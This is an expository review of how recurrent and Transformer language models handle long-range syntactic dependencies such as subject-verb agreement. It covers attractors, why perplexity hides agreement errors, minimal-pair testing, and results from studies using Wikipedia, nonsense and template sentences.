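# Long-range syntactic dependencies in recurrent and other sequential language models: failures and how they are measured

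## What long-range dependencies are and why perplexity hides errors on them

A long-range dependency is a grammatical relation between two words that can be any number of words apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is right next to the verb. English speakers get most such relations right without thinking, but the language models of the 2010s were less reliable. Most were recurrent neural networks, which predicted ordinary text better than earlier kinds of system but often gave "is" a higher probability than "are" in sentences like this one. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) reported such errors on sentences from Wikipedia, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the errors come from the networks, their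 training or the tests.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. After "Thanks for all the", a model has some probability for "fish", another for "help", and so on through its whole vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a sentence:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

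A neural language model is trained on text alone, without labels marking which word is the subject or whether it is singular. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, illustrates one training step with the sentence "the cat is on the mat". After "cat", the network computes a probability for each word of the language. The next word is "is", so the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make "is" a little more probable in similar contexts. The network learns about grammar only to the extent that this helps it predict words.

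The oldest kind of language model, the n-gram model, predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, often four. It cannot capture agreement in general, because a subject can always be longer than that window. A recurrent network has no such fixed limit. It reads a sentence from left to right and represents everything up to the current word in a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, call the hidden state a bottleneck because the network computes each new state from only the previous state and the new word. It has no access to earlier states, so it cannot recover the plural of "keys" if the current state does not encode it.

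The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the problem with "The flights the airline was canceling were full". After "airline", the network's state, a single vector, has to favour "was" while preserving the plural of "flights" for a verb three words later. Training is also difficult because the error at "were" has to travel back through the sentence to the computation at "flights". Each step multiplies the error by more numbers, often shrinking it to almost nothing. When this happens, the network learns little from distant words.

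The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was the usual remedy. It carries a second vector, the context c, beside the hidden state h, and controls both with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers, each of which tends towards 0 or 1, and the network computes it afresh at every word from the current word and the previous hidden state. At word t,

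cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ  and  hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate f erases entries of the old context where it is near 0 and keeps them where it is near 1. The vector g holds candidate new information, and the add gate i selects which parts of it to store. The output gate o selects what the current prediction may use. So an entry that encodes "plural subject, verb still to come" could survive the words "the airline was canceling", provided that the forget gate stays near 1 for that entry and nothing overwrites it. The architecture allows this. Whether training on text actually produces it is an empirical question.

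Virtually all language models today are Transformers, which use self-attention instead of compressing a sentence into a running state. For each prediction, a Transformer computes a weight for every earlier word and takes a weighted average of the vectors that represent those words. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, a model about to predict a verb might give a high weight to the verb's subject even when the subject is far back. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) point out in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* that information from d words ago reaches an LSTM's prediction through a number of successive updates that grows with d, but reaches a Transformer's in a constant number. A Transformer can still fail to pick the right word, however, and in their agreement tests an LSTM outperformed a Transformer trained on the same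 text.

Both networks are sequential models in that their input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and nothing in their design represents phrases or trees.

### Four kinds of dependency

Researchers have studied subject-verb agreement more than any other long-range dependency. An English present-tense verb takes its number from the head of its subject, which is the main noun of the subject phrase, such as "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet".

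A reflexive pronoun such as "himself" needs an antecedent in the same clause that matches it in number and gender. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) uses the sentence "The manager that the architects like doubted himself". "Themselves" would be wrong because "the architects", although nearer to the pronoun, is in the relative clause, and the pronoun is in the main clause.

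Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that, to a first approximation, need a negation in the right place. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" is grammatical, but "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" is not, although "no" precedes "ever" in both. The rule depends on the sentence's tree, which shows how its phrases nest inside one another. The smallest phrase around the negative noun phrase must also contain "ever". That phrase is the whole sentence in the first example, but in the second it is only the relative clause "that no security guards like", which doesn't contain "ever".

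The last kind, the filler-gap dependency, links a fronted phrase to an empty position later in the sentence. In "I know who you insulted yesterday", the filler "who" stands for the person insulted, and the gap is after "insulted", where the object would normally go. A filler without a gap is ungrammatical ("I know who you insulted your aunt yesterday"), and so is a gap without a filler ("I know that you insulted yesterday").

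### The nearest noun, and what makes a sentence hard

A system with no grammar could get most agreement right by matching each verb to the nearest noun before it, which is usually the subject. The rule also works when another noun intervenes, if that noun has the same number as the subject, as in "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients". It fails in "The length of the forewings is 12-13". Psycholinguists call "forewings" an attractor, a noun that stands between subject and verb and has the opposite number from the subject. The rule is always wrong when the last noun before the verb is an attractor.

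Attractors are rare. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reused a Wikipedia test set of about 1.2 million sentences from Linzen and colleagues (2016), in which 94.7% of the verbs had no attractor. Linzen and colleagues had trained a network that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still chose the right number for about 95% of verbs. A model can therefore score well over all verbs with hardly any knowledge of syntax. Other shortcuts fail on other sentences. For example, a preference for agreeing with the first noun would give "smile" instead of "smiles" in "The bankers knew the officer smiles".

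It is tempting to call all the difficult sentences "long", but length and attractors vary independently, as these examples from the 2016 study make plain:

| Beginning of the sentence | Words between subject and verb | Attractors |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are … | 3 | 1 |
| The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is … | 10 | 0 |
| The ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive is … | 11 | 3 |

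*Under the Hood* (2018), a study of how recurrent networks track agreement, uses a separate term, "context size", for the number of words in the middle column. The number of words alone has a limited effect on errors. When no noun intervened, the error rate of an LSTM that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically to predict verb number hardly rose as the distance increased to 15 words.

Distance in the tree is separate from the number of words between two items. In all three sentences of the table, the verb attaches directly to its own subject, however many words lie between them. Harder sentences have more nesting. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", both subjects come before either verb, and the inner subject's verb comes first. A gap can also sit several clauses below its filler. The gap in "I know who my brother said you insulted" is one clause deeper than the gap in "I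 know who you insulted", whereas adding a few adverbs to either sentence would make it longer but no deeper. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), LSTMs handled longer dependencies than those in their training data, but not deeper ones.

The position of a single attractor can affect agreement errors even when the distance between subject and verb is fixed. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023) kept six words between subject and verb and moved only the attractor. It is next to the verb in "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" and two words away from it in "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs". In the control sentences, the six words included no noun. The researchers analysed the judgements of 34 English speakers and the output of two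 Transformers, one of them an open 1.3-billion-parameter model patterned on GPT-3. Both people and models made more errors when the attractor was next to the verb, but the models fell close to chance there, while people were still mostly correct. The exact rates deserve little weight because there were only five sentences for each combination of conditions, but subject-verb distance cannot explain the difference, since it never changed. The researchers suspect that the adjacent words caused the errors, because "journalists climb" is an ordinary pair, but they concede that interference in memory between the two nouns might also account for them.

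### Perplexity and surprisal

Engineers usually judge a language model by how well it predicts text that it has not seen in training. The surprisal of a word w in a context C is

S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C)

measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Perplexity summarizes a whole text of N words:

PPL = p(w₁, …, w_N)^(−1/N)

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) give the formulas for surprisal and perplexity in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. If surprisal is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, its average is the loss that training minimizes, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among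 50 equally likely words.

Perplexity hides errors on long-range dependencies because it averages over all words, and most words depend on their immediate neighbours and the topic. As Marvin and Linzen argue, it therefore mainly measures how well a model knows which words go together and what makes sense.

Suppose 0.2% of the words in a text are verbs that follow an attractor, and an improved model doubles the probability of the correct form at each of them, with everything else unchanged. Doubling a probability lowers the loss at that word by ln 2 (0.693 nats). The average loss falls by 0.002 × ln 2 = 0.0014 nats, and perplexity falls from 50 to 50 × e^(−0.0014), or about 49.93. Now suppose the old model gave "is" a probability of 0.15 and "are" only 0.10 after "The keys to the cabinet". Doubling raises "are" to 0.20, so the new model prefers the correct verb. If the other verbs were like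 this one, the model would go from always wrong to always right on verbs that follow an attractor, while its perplexity would fall by only 0.07. Raising the probability of every word in the text by 0.14% would lower perplexity by the same amount.

The assumed 0.2% is realistic. The test set of Kuncoro and colleagues contains 64,750 verbs with at least one attractor among 26.5 million words, or 0.24%. This figure is rough because the set includes only one verb from each sentence. Verbs with three or more attractors make up about one word in 9,600.

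Perplexity and accuracy on long-range dependencies also diverge in actual models. Kuncoro and colleagues compared an LSTM with a network that builds a phrase-structure tree as it generates a sentence. The LSTM had the better perplexity, 72.6 against 77.9, but about twice the error rate on verbs with four or five attractors. However, Millière notes that in a 2018 study by Gulordava and colleagues, the recurrent networks that predicted words best also did best on agreement. Perplexity is a fair sign of general quality among similar networks, but it is too coarse to show whether a model has learned a particular dependency.

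### The minimal-pair criterion

Researchers needed to test models at the points in a sentence where grammar determines which word is correct. They can do this with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The comparison is necessary because a single sentence's probability doesn't show whether it is grammatical. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but extremely improbable. No probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero.

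The comparison takes two forms. One looks at a single word after a shared beginning:

p(are | The keys to the cabinet) > p(is | The keys to the cabinet)

The other looks at whole sentences:

p(The keys to the cabinet are rusty) > p(The keys to the cabinet is rusty)

The one-word form is the cleaner test, but Marvin and Linzen point out that it works only if the error depends on a single word and everything needed to detect it comes before that word. Their counterexample is "No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here". These sentences differ in their first word, but the second goes wrong only at "ever", which both contain. Because the sentences have no shared beginning to condition on, researchers have to compare them as a whole. Alternatively, when a later word exposes the error, they can compare that word's probability after the two different beginnings.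 Researchers who work on filler-gap dependencies compare surprisal in this way, across four versions of a sentence.

The two forms can give different results because a whole-sentence score also includes the words after the verb. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a large collection of minimal pairs, give the example of "The cats are numerous". "Numerous" is far more likely after "are" than after "is", so a model could wrongly give "is" the higher probability at the verb and still give the correct sentence the higher total score. On the BLiMP data, the scoring methods gave broadly similar results on average but differed for some constructions.

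A model can pass either form of test without using syntax. Linzen recalls a 2001 experiment in which a recurrent network preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". A model that sees only one preceding word has the same preference, because "who is" is much more frequent than "who crying", so the result doesn't show that the network had learned which auxiliary moves to the front in a question. Meaning can also indicate the right answer. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", the verb has to go with "dogs" because parks do not bark. A pair tests grammar only to the extent that its designer has removed such cues.

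## Verb agreement in Wikipedia and in meaningless sentences

Linzen and colleagues found in 2016 that an LSTM language model chose the wrong verb form in about a third of Wikipedia sentences with one attractor, and that a far larger model from Google did hardly better. In 2018, a team that again included Linzen trained LSTMs more carefully and got many fewer errors on the same kind of sentence. These LSTMs also chose the right form most of the time in meaningless sentences, where it doesn't help to know that dogs bark and parks don't.

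### Agreement problems from Wikipedia

Any English sentence with a present-tense verb can become an agreement problem. The researcher cuts the sentence off just before the verb and asks whether a singular or a plural verb should follow, and the verb the writer used is the answer. Linzen and colleagues made about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 50 words. They did not need to identify any subjects, and they used an automatic parser only afterwards, to sort the test sentences by difficulty.

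They trained their networks on 9% of the problems, about 121,500, and kept 90% for testing. They reversed the usual split because hard sentences are so rare that a small test set would contain too few of them. Based on the counts Kuncoro and colleagues give for the same data, 120,000 problems would include only about 55 with four attractors.

The networks were small, with 50 units (entries of the hidden state) and a vector of 50 numbers for each word. They received words as arbitrary symbols, without spellings such as the "-s" in "keys", so they had to learn from context which nouns are plural. They learned this very well, since the direction in which the word vectors varied most separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. The researchers also replaced words outside the 10,000 most frequent with part-of-speech tags that give a noun's number. Most wrong verb forms therefore probably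 occur because the networks fail to identify the subject, not because they misclassify it as singular or plural.

### Four training objectives

A language model might get agreement wrong because LSTMs cannot learn the dependency, or because they don't learn it from predicting the next word. To distinguish these explanations, Linzen and colleagues trained LSTMs under four objectives, three of which include direct information about grammar.

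| Objective | Input | Output | Errors on all test verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The keys to the cabinet, plus the coming verb in its singular form ("is") | singular or plural | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality judgement | The keys to the cabinet are here | grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | The keys to the cabinet | a probability for every possible next word | 6.78% |

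Number prediction is the most direct task. During training, the network receives the correct answer for each problem, and the task also reveals that a verb comes next. In verb inflection, the network is also given the verb, whose meaning can help identify the subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", only "people" makes sense with "eat". This extra information reduced errors very slightly.

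To train a network to judge grammaticality, the researchers flipped the number of the verb in half the training sentences. The network read each whole sentence and then received a single label, which didn't indicate which word was wrong. Its error rate was 2.5%, three times that of the number-prediction network but still low for such indirect training.

The language model received no grammatical labels. The researchers scored it with the one-word comparison described earlier, using the two forms of the verb in the original sentence.

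The number of most verbs is easy to predict, so these percentages are best compared with a baseline, the network mentioned earlier that received only the nouns of each sentence. It made errors on 4.2% of verbs when given only common nouns, and on 4.5% when also given pronouns and proper names. The full number-prediction network made about a fifth as many errors, so it must have used verbs and function words such as "of" and "that". The language model did worse than the noun-only network, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the noun-only network was trained on explicit number labels.

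### Attractors, relative clauses and distance

The number-prediction network's error rate rose only slightly when nouns came between the subject and the verb, as long as the last of them had the same number as the subject. With a singular subject, the error rate was 0.4% when no noun intervened, 0.7% when the last intervening noun was singular and 6.5% when it was plural. With a plural subject, it was 1% when no noun intervened, 1.4% when the last intervening noun was plural and 5.4% when it was singular. The noun-only network was wrong in 40% to 46% of the sentences whose last intervening noun differed in number from the subject.

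To measure the effect of several attractors, the researchers left out sentences in which another intervening noun matched the subject in number, since it might cancel that effect. They kept "The roses in the vase by the door are red" but not "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red". Errors rose gradually with the number of attractors and reached 17.6% at four. The noun-only network had an error rate of up to 84% there, so the full network had clearly learned more than a rule about the order of nouns. Always answering "singular" would be wrong about 32% of the time over the whole corpus, because that is the share of subjects that are plural.

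The model relied heavily on function words, though. Among sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun, its error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause separated the subject from the verb, and 9.9% when there was a relative clause that began with a word like "that". Without such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill", the error rate rose to 25%. A relative clause has its own subject and verb, and "that" marks where it begins. When "that" is missing, as in this example, the only sign of a new clause is that "this article" directly follows "landmarks".

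The activity inside the network fits this explanation. Linzen and colleagues compared sentence beginnings like "The toy of the boys", where the next verb agrees with "toy", with ones like "The toy that the boys", where it agrees with "boys". One unit held the grammatical number of "toy" throughout "of the boys", but reset at "that" and took on the number of "boys". But after "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the network had drifted back to predicting a plural verb, although "man" needs a singular one.

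The researchers also read 200 of the sentences that most of their 20 training runs had got wrong. Some errors had little to do with distance. The networks predicted a singular verb after "Conservation refugees", apparently treating "conservation" as the head, and a plural one after "The ship that the player drives", perhaps because "drives" can also be a plural noun. In a few cases, such as "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy for a 62 kilobyte article", the networks' verb was arguably as good as the writer's.

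As noted earlier, distance alone, up to 15 words, did little harm to the number-prediction network, even though most subjects in its training text stood next to their verbs or one word away. This doesn't prove that the language model was equally robust, but a much later study points the same way. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested Transformers on agreement in 101 languages and measured how far the log probability of the correct sentence exceeded that of the incorrect one. In the best models, attractors shrank this margin, but greater distance between subject and verb did not.

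### The small language model and Google's large one

Attractors increased errors much more in the language model than in the three networks with grammatical labels. The language model's error rate was 32.6% with one attractor; with four, it was about 70%, as Kuncoro and colleagues read the published graph. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the attractors must have pushed the model's predictions towards the wrong form, rather than just making them uncertain.

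Comparing this model with the others was arguably unfair, because it had to use its 50 units to predict one of 10,000 words, whereas the number-prediction network only had to choose between two answers. A larger language model might have had enough capacity to learn agreement as well. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested one of the strongest language models available, which Google researchers had trained on a billion words. It had two LSTM layers of 8,192 units each and 1.04 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), almost 2,000 times as many as the small model. Because it took about five seconds to process each sentence, they tested it on a random sample of 500 sentences for each number of attractors.

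With one attractor, the Google model chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Additional attractors reduced its accuracy less than the small model's, but with four, it still made more errors than a rule of always choosing the singular would.

The researchers concluded that LSTMs can learn agreement fairly well when trained specifically for it, but that next-word prediction "is not by itself sufficient" for learning such dependencies. They recommended adding a more direct training signal when an application needs correct syntax. They also thought the result made LSTMs less plausible as a model of how children learn language, since children aren't given labels for a verb's number.

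The experiments support the first half of this conclusion well. A 50-unit LSTM got 99% of verbs right overall and most of the hardest ones. The second half, about what next-word prediction cannot do, rested on two language models, a very small one trained only once and a large one trained on different text. Another model with the same objective and better training might still succeed.

### Building sentences without meaning

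The 2016 test could make models look better than they were, because the meaning of its natural sentences often revealed which word was the subject. A follow-up, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), removed these cues with a method based on Chomsky's observation that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful.

They began with treebanks, collections of text in which the grammatical links between words are marked. They searched these for pairs of linked words with at least three words between them. The earlier word is the cue and the later one is the target. They grouped the pairs into constructions by the parts of speech involved, and kept a construction only if its cues and targets always agreed in number and it had at least ten singular and ten plural examples. This filter keeps subject-verb pairs but excludes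 verb-object pairs, because any verb form can take a singular or a plural object.

The search found agreement between many kinds of words. In the English sentence "It presents the case for marriage equality and states…", the cue is the verb "presents" and the target is "states", which must agree with the cue because both verbs have the subject "It". The researchers made nine nonsense versions of each original sentence by replacing every content word (noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name or numeral) with a random word that had the same part of speech and grammatical features. Function words stayed in place. One result was "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds…". A model passes if, after "and", it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find".

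The singular form "finds" follows only from its link to "stays" and "it". The meanings of "shuttle" and "honesty" don't help predict it, and no familiar string of words leads up to it. But the substitution ignores which verbs can take an object, so "it stays the shuttle" is odd in its grammar as well as its meaning. Some nonsense sentences were therefore harder than they would have been if the substitution had removed only meaning.

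### Scores in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues applied the method to Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. For each language they used 90 million words of Wikipedia, most of it for training and the rest for validation. They trained 68 LSTMs per language, varying size, learning rate and other settings, and averaged the scores of the five models with the lowest perplexity on the validation text. The networks received no information about agreement beyond the text itself.

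They compared these networks with three simpler models. The first always chose whichever of the two forms was more frequent in the training text. The second was a conventional 5-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences. The third was an LSTM that received only a five-word window but, unlike the 5-gram model, could generalize from one word to similar words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first for original and then for nonsense sentences.

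| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions | 8 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram counts | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM with five-word window | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM with full context | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

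On the meaningless sentences, the 5-gram counts were about as accurate as always choosing the more frequent form, evidently because the substitution had removed the clues that short word sequences provide. The full LSTM's accuracy fell by between 6.6 percentage points (Italian) and 13.9 (Hebrew) but stayed well above that of the counts in every language, so some of what it had learned about agreement did not depend on the particular words.

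The LSTM with the short window did surprisingly well given that the window should have excluded the cue, partly because many of these dependencies are not very long. The average number of words between cue and target ranged from 3.6 in Hebrew to 4.5 in Italian, and the minimum was three. When exactly three words intervene, the cue is the fourth word before the target and still falls within the window. The full LSTM outscored this model by 3.1 points on nonsense sentences in Russian and 15.9 in English, which is more direct evidence that it used distant words.

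Accuracy also rose as perplexity fell. Across the 68 LSTMs for each language, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.55 (Hebrew) to −0.78 (English). Squaring these figures shows that perplexity is associated with about 30% of the variation in accuracy in Hebrew and 61% in English. Settings that improved next-word prediction therefore tended to improve agreement too, which undermines the idea that training for next-word prediction does not improve agreement. This result is consistent with the earlier cases in which two architectures ranked one way on perplexity and the opposite way on agreement, because it compares only LSTMs with different settings.

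### Italian speakers on the same sentences

A score of 85.5% on nonsense sentences is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Gulordava and colleagues gave the whole Italian set, 119 original sentences and 1,071 nonsense ones, to Italian speakers on a crowdworking site. Participants saw each sentence up to the target word and chose the more plausible of its two forms. To hide the purpose of the test, the researchers mixed in an equal number of unrelated sentences, and they excluded anyone who got more than 20% of the clear-cut ones among these wrong. Each test sentence received an average of about 9.5 judgements.

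| | Italian speakers | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Nonsense sentences | 88.4% | 85.5% |

People's accuracy fell 6.1 points on meaningless sentences, almost the same as the LSTM's 6.6. People and the LSTM also tended to make errors on the same sentences, and the LSTM's probability advantage for the correct form tended to be larger when more participants chose that form. Both did worse with more attractors, especially in meaningless sentences, although the set allowed comparisons only up to two attractors.

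Both the participants and the LSTM had difficulty with a construction in which some "errors" were reasonable readings. In "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale", literally "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", only the singular adjective is scored as correct, because the adjective modified the first noun in the original sentence. With random words, a reader can also attach it to "regolamenti" (rules) and choose the plural "pedonali", which is grammatical but counted as a mistake. By this scoring, participants were right in 79.4% of the nonsense sentences of this type and the LSTM in 76.9%.

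Other Italian items were easier than their length suggests. In "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), the target "giovanile" has to agree with "inutile", but the nearer adjective "festivo" is also singular and provides the same information. Replacing the words does not remove this cue, because the replacements keep their endings. On nonsense sentences with such adjective strings, the LSTM got 98.1% right and people 98.0%. Sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb better test whether a model tracks a distant word. On nonsense versions of these, the LSTM scored 92.5% and people 92.3%.

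### How much tuning explains

Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the 2016 test set. They took 2,000 sentences for each of zero, one and two attractors, and all the usable sentences with three (1,329) and four (347), after removing those that appeared in their training text. Their network made far fewer errors than the Google model made in 2016, and came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on number prediction. This is strong evidence against the claim that next-word prediction is insufficient, since the new network was trained only on that task.

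It is unclear why the new LSTM did better than the small model of 2016. It had about 25 times as much training text, up to 13 times as many units and a vocabulary five times as large, and it was among the best of dozens of attempts. The researchers credited careful tuning but left the question of which differences mattered to later work. Tuning alone can greatly reduce errors. Kuncoro and colleagues used the 2016 training data and the same 50 units, and cut the error rate on sentences with one attractor from 32.6% to 8.0%. So about three quarters of the small model's errors on these sentences were not due to next-word prediction itself or to the size of the network.

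The Google result is harder to explain. Kuncoro and colleagues retested the same published model and found 8.0% errors with one attractor, where the 2016 paper had reported 28.5%. The two teams most likely ran or scored the model differently. Nobody had retrained the model, so better training cannot explain the gap, and if both teams sampled 500 sentences at random, chance would shift the error rate by only two or three points. Until someone identifies the difference, the 28.5% figure is poor evidence that large LSTM language models fail at agreement.

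The better networks still made more errors with each added attractor, so that part of the 2016 finding held. Linzen pointed out in 2018 that even the larger LSTMs made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none. He also accepted that the results on nonsense sentences show that networks learn some of the syntax behind agreement. Later researchers have mostly adopted the more favourable reading. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers, cites the 2018 study for the observation that models trained only to predict words acquire a substantial knowledge of syntax.

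### The weight of 41 English sentences

The favourable reading for English rests on only 41 original sentences, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. If they were a random sample of such sentences, a score of 81.0% would have a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 41), or about 6 points, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 69% and 93%. The margin of ±2.0 points that Gulordava and colleagues give covers only the variation among their five networks. On the original sentences, the LSTM's 15-point advantage over always choosing the more frequent form amounts to about six sentences.

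The 369 English nonsense sentences are nine versions of each of the same 41 frames, so they do not add new sentence structures to the sample. If a frame has an unusual structure or permits a second reading, all nine versions are likely to share the problem.

The overall drop of 7 points in English also combines two opposite changes. The English test set had only two constructions, and the published scores imply about 25 original sentences of one and 16 of the other. In the larger group, an embedded clause separates the subject from its verb. This is the construction closest to the one that Linzen and colleagues had tested, and the LSTM's accuracy on it fell 21 points, from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonsense versions. The loss was the same in Hebrew but less than one point in Italian. In the smaller group, which has joined verbs like "presents … and states", English accuracy rose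 from 67.5% to 82.5%. The researchers attribute the low starting point to phrases such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be possible as a noun, and the replacement words were less often ambiguous in this way.

The English nonsense sentences also contain few attractors. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) reused 383 of the English pairs, of which 311 had no attractor, 63 had one and 9 had two. The sentences therefore test whether a model can connect two words over a short stretch of nonsense, but rarely include the attractors that produced the failures of 2016. The Hebrew and Russian sets are much larger, with 373 and 442 original sentences and a standard error of about one point. The evidence that LSTMs learn agreement independently of meaning is strongest in these languages and in Italian, all of which mark number on more words than English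 does.

Goldberg tested BERT, a Transformer that Google had released the year before. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of an LSTM that sees only the preceding words. On the Wikipedia sentences of 2016, BERT chose the right verb form in 96% to 97% of cases, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense pairs, the smaller of its two versions scored 83% and the larger 80%, against the LSTM's 74.1%. BERT thus did much worse on the nonsense pairs than on Wikipedia, even though most of the pairs it got wrong had no attractor. Either it relied on meaning more than its Wikipedia scores suggest, or many of these pairs are faulty or ambiguous.

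Human judgements of English nonsense help to choose between these explanations, but the 2018 study had collected them only for Italian. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested nine sentence structures, from "The author laughs" to "The author the mechanics like smiles", with 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless examples of each. They took the meaningful examples from Marvin and Linzen's 2018 test set and generated the meaningless ones from random words. They asked 270 people which of two versions was more correct, and had BERT fill in the verb. People did worse on nonsense in every structure except the simplest, and their accuracy tended to fall most when there was an attractor. Since people also do worse on nonsense, a model's drop in accuracy there doesn't prove that it lacks grammar. But BERT's accuracy fell more than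 people's when an attractor was present, which suggests that it depended more on meaning in those sentences. Some of the loss may come from less familiar words, because the meaningless sentences also used a much wider vocabulary.

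## Constructed sentence pairs and the effect of retraining the same network

Forty-one English sentences are too few to show which constructions a network gets wrong. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen built a much larger test from sentences they constructed. Their LSTM scored close to 50% on several kinds of long-distance agreement, where people scored about 85%. In 2019, another team trained an LSTM of the same size on the same text and matched people's average on agreement. Much of the original failure therefore came from how one particular network was trained and tested, though some errors remained.

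### Templates in place of corpus sentences

Marvin and Linzen decided against using sentences from a corpus because hard constructions are rare there and difficult to find. Collecting all the relative clauses of a certain kind requires parsing every sentence, and automatic parsers are most likely to fail on the complex ones. Natural sentences also differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model gets one right and another wrong.

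A template is a small grammar with lists of words for its slots. The one for simple agreement is:

Sentence → D MS MV
D → the
MS → author, pilot, surgeon, …
MV → laughs, smiles, swims, …

D is the determiner, MS the main subject and MV the main verb. A program fills the slots with every possible combination of words. Ten nouns, each singular or plural, and seven verb phrases make 140 grammatical sentences. Changing the verb's number gives each sentence an ungrammatical partner ("The author laugh"). Longer templates add slots, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles". Separate lists for people and things rule out sentences like "The apple laughs", so the sentences are plausible, unlike the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues.

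Marvin and Linzen report about 350,000 sentence pairs. Their counts for each construction add up to about 337,000, but these seem to include both sentences in each pair (280 for simple agreement), so there are probably about half that many pairs.

All these sentences come from a small vocabulary. Every relative clause in the agreement templates uses "like", "admire", "hate" or "love". In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of verbs matters. They kept the beginnings of the sentences and tested GPT-2 XL, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,265 verbs instead of a handful. Accuracy fell from 96% to 76% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, and from 99% to 89% when an object relative clause did. The models they tested were generally more accurate on verbs to which the models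 assigned a high probability in the context, so a high score on the templates doesn't show that a model can inflect every verb correctly. Researchers still use the templates, sometimes with longer verb lists. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of which parts of a network handle agreement, scores about 1,100 verb pairs at once.

### Fifteen constructions, three models and 84 people

Ten of the 15 constructions test subject-verb agreement. The verb is close to its subject in simple agreement, in a sentential complement ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") and in a short coordination ("The senator smiles and laughs"). It is further away in a long coordination ("The manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows") and when a prepositional phrase or a subject relative clause ("The officers that love the skater smile") separates the two.

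The other four agreement constructions use object relative clauses, in which the noun before the clause is the object of the clause's verb, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". The error can be in the main verb ("swim") or in the embedded verb ("loves"), and the sentence can include or omit "that". Three more constructions test reflexive pronouns, and two test negative polarity items.

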